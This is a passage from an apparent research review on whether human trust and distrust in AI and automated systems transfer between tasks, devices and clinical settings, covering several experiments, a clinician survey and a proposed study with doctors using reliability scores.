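A doctor who moves from the tumour classifier to the skin program changes both the task and the system. Okuoka and colleagues studied a change of this kind in an online experiment in Japanese with 600 people. Before and after watching an animation of a self-driving car parking successfully, participants rated how much they trusted a second device, either a self-driving truck or a delivery drone.

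Participants trusted the second device more after the car had parked. Their trust rose about as much for the drone as for the truck, although a car's parking is better evidence about how a truck will perform. They transferred their trust without much regard for whether the new system deserved it. One participant wrote that the drone would probably do well because the parking had been so smooth.

The experiment had no group that rated the second device twice without seeing the car park, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions again. Okuoka and colleagues also showed participants only successes and didn't check whether participants had noticed that the two devices were different.

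In some versions of the experiment, an animated character with a name and a voice appeared to operate the devices. General trust rose less when each device had its own character than when one character moved from the first device to the second, which suggests that separate characters limit transfer. But neither version differed clearly from having no character, so the effect is uncertain. It is still relevant to hospitals, which may be tempted to present all their AI programs as a single assistant. That could encourage doctors to trust every program equally.

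Distrust after a failure may spread in a similar way. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions. In Lee and See's terms, the first driver's trust has high functional specificity and the second's has low specificity.

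Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, credit the key finding to Keller and Rice (2009), whose participants trusted reliable aids less when other aids made errors. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, reports that Lyons, Mator and colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced pilots, who each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, such as lagging behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilots had to report errors, and at the end of each mission they chose one drone to attack a target.

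One drone's error did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and supposed abilities made no clear difference either, so the study doesn't support the idea that separate identities keep trust in one drone from affecting trust in another. But Lyons told Dolan that this was one study with a small sample and that others need to replicate it. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

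The task also made it easy to tell the drones apart. Pilots could see which one had fallen behind, and according to Mator and Piper, they were asked in a questionnaire after each mission to name any drone that had made an error. By contrast, a doctor who hears that "the AI" missed a tumour may not know which program was responsible.

Other research found that distrust does spread between unrelated systems. In *One Bad Apple* (2024), as Biswas and colleagues summarise it, Richardson and colleagues had people use several algorithms for prediction tasks. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a loss of confidence in how well humans and AI can work together. If the same happened in a hospital, one bad program could make staff less willing to use a good one.

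Biswas and colleagues also describe *The AI Double Standard* by Manoli and colleagues (2025), in which people who saw one AI system behave harmfully then thought worse of AI systems in general. They generalised more than people who had seen a human behave in the same way. This finding concerns what Everett and colleagues call moral trust, which an accurate reliability score would do little to restore.

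The pilots' experience may have helped them judge each system separately, but their study also differed from the others in its size, the seriousness of the errors and how easy it was to see which system had failed. Testing whether expertise made the difference would require a study that gave experts and novices the same task.

### What kind of transfer each experiment tested

Nearly all of these experiments tested whether people's level of trust carries over from one task or system to another. The table sorts them by what people could have carried over.

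| Experiment | From | To | What could carry over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | One task | Another task, same AI | Level of trust | Partial carry-over |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | One type of question | Another type, same AI | Willingness to rely on a score | More than half of the fall spread |
| Soh and colleagues | One task | Another task, same robot | Level of trust | More between similar tasks |
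| Law and colleagues | Spaceship | Warehouse, same robot | Level of trust | No overall difference |
| Okuoka and colleagues | One device | Another device | Level of trust | Rise, whatever the device |
| Lyons and colleagues | One drone | Other drones | Level of trust | No significant fall |
| Richardson and colleagues | One algorithm | Unrelated algorithms | Willingness to use them | Fall |
| Manoli and colleagues | One AI system | AI in general | Moral trust | Fall |

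Transferred trust stays calibrated only if people transfer more of it between similar systems and less between different ones. Soh and colleagues found some evidence that people do this, and the betting game provided a little, but Okuoka and colleagues found none.

The betting game is the only one of these experiments in which people used a confidence score, and it comes closest to the doctor's situation. But one system produced all the scores, and on ordinary questions a score meant the same for trivia as for mathematics. Participants never had to switch from a score they had learned to read to one with a different meaning. The experiment therefore can't show whether a doctor who has learned to recheck cases the tumour classifier scores at 0.7 would also recheck those the skin program scores at 0.7, or whether doing so would be a mistake.

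None of the experiments measured whether a general habit of checking carries over from one task to another. Participants in the betting game had nothing to check, because the facts were invented. Those who used the AI assistant could answer a question themselves, but the researchers didn't test whether practice at spotting the AI's grammar mistakes made people better at spotting its bad travel plans.

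### Clinicians in different settings

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare whether they would trust an AI's recommendations for different patients. Most of the clinicians worked in intensive care or emergency departments.

| Patient | Would trust the AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on an ordinary ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
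| Deteriorating, on an ordinary ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| In the emergency department, without a clear diagnosis | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |

The same people answered all four questions, so the fall from 75% to 44% isn't due to differences between groups of staff. It shows that clinicians' trust in medical AI varies with the setting. But the survey didn't test whether trust transfers, because the patients were hypothetical and the clinicians had no experience with a particular program that they could have carried from the ward to intensive care.

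The survey also can't show whether the lower trust was a mistake. Clinicians may have thought an AI would be less accurate for very sick patients, which would be a difference in trust. Or they may have trusted it to be just as accurate but required higher accuracy before acting, because an error in intensive care can kill.

People also have different expectations of AI in different domains. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians rate hypothetical AI tools. Participants trusted tools for insurance most, healthcare a little less, and personal relationships least. Those with a more favourable general attitude to AI gave higher ratings, which is another reason to think that disposition may partly explain why trust in two systems is correlated. An experiment on transfer therefore needs a comparison group that encounters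 only the second system, as Law and colleagues had. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people's trust in the second system comes from their experience with the first or from expectations they already had.

Darla and colleagues suggest that hospitals could introduce AI for less seriously ill patients first and extend it as clinicians gain confidence. They didn't test this idea but propose it for future research. The plan depends on trust transferring from one group of patients to another, and it would be safe only if the program's reliability transferred too. Epic's sepsis model gives reason to doubt that it would, because the model did worse in hospitals where most cases began after patients had left the emergency department. Clinicians who came to trust a program on the ward could then over-rely on it in intensive care. The hospital would have to check the program's scores on critically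 ill patients before extending its use to them.

Experience with AI in general may not raise trust much, but the evidence is limited. Of the 57 clinicians, 22 had used AI in their work. Their odds of trusting it with stable patients were 0.79 times those of the others, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 2.69. The interval is so wide that experience could make clinicians much more trusting or much less.

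None of these studies trained clinicians to use reliability scores in one domain and then tested them in another. An experiment to test whether trust transfers could have half the doctors practise on tumour scans with scores and the other half on the same predictions without scores. All the doctors would then use the skin program with scores. For some doctors in each half, a score of 0.9 would mean what it had meant for the tumour scans, while for the rest, predictions scored 0.9 would be right only 70% of the time.

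If practice with scores had only made doctors more trusting, they would accept more of the skin program's predictions at every score than doctors who hadn't practiced. If they had carried over what a score of 0.9 meant, they would do better than the other doctors when its meaning stayed the same and worse when it changed. If they had learned to check what a score means before using it, they would notice the change sooner, provided they found out which predictions were right.
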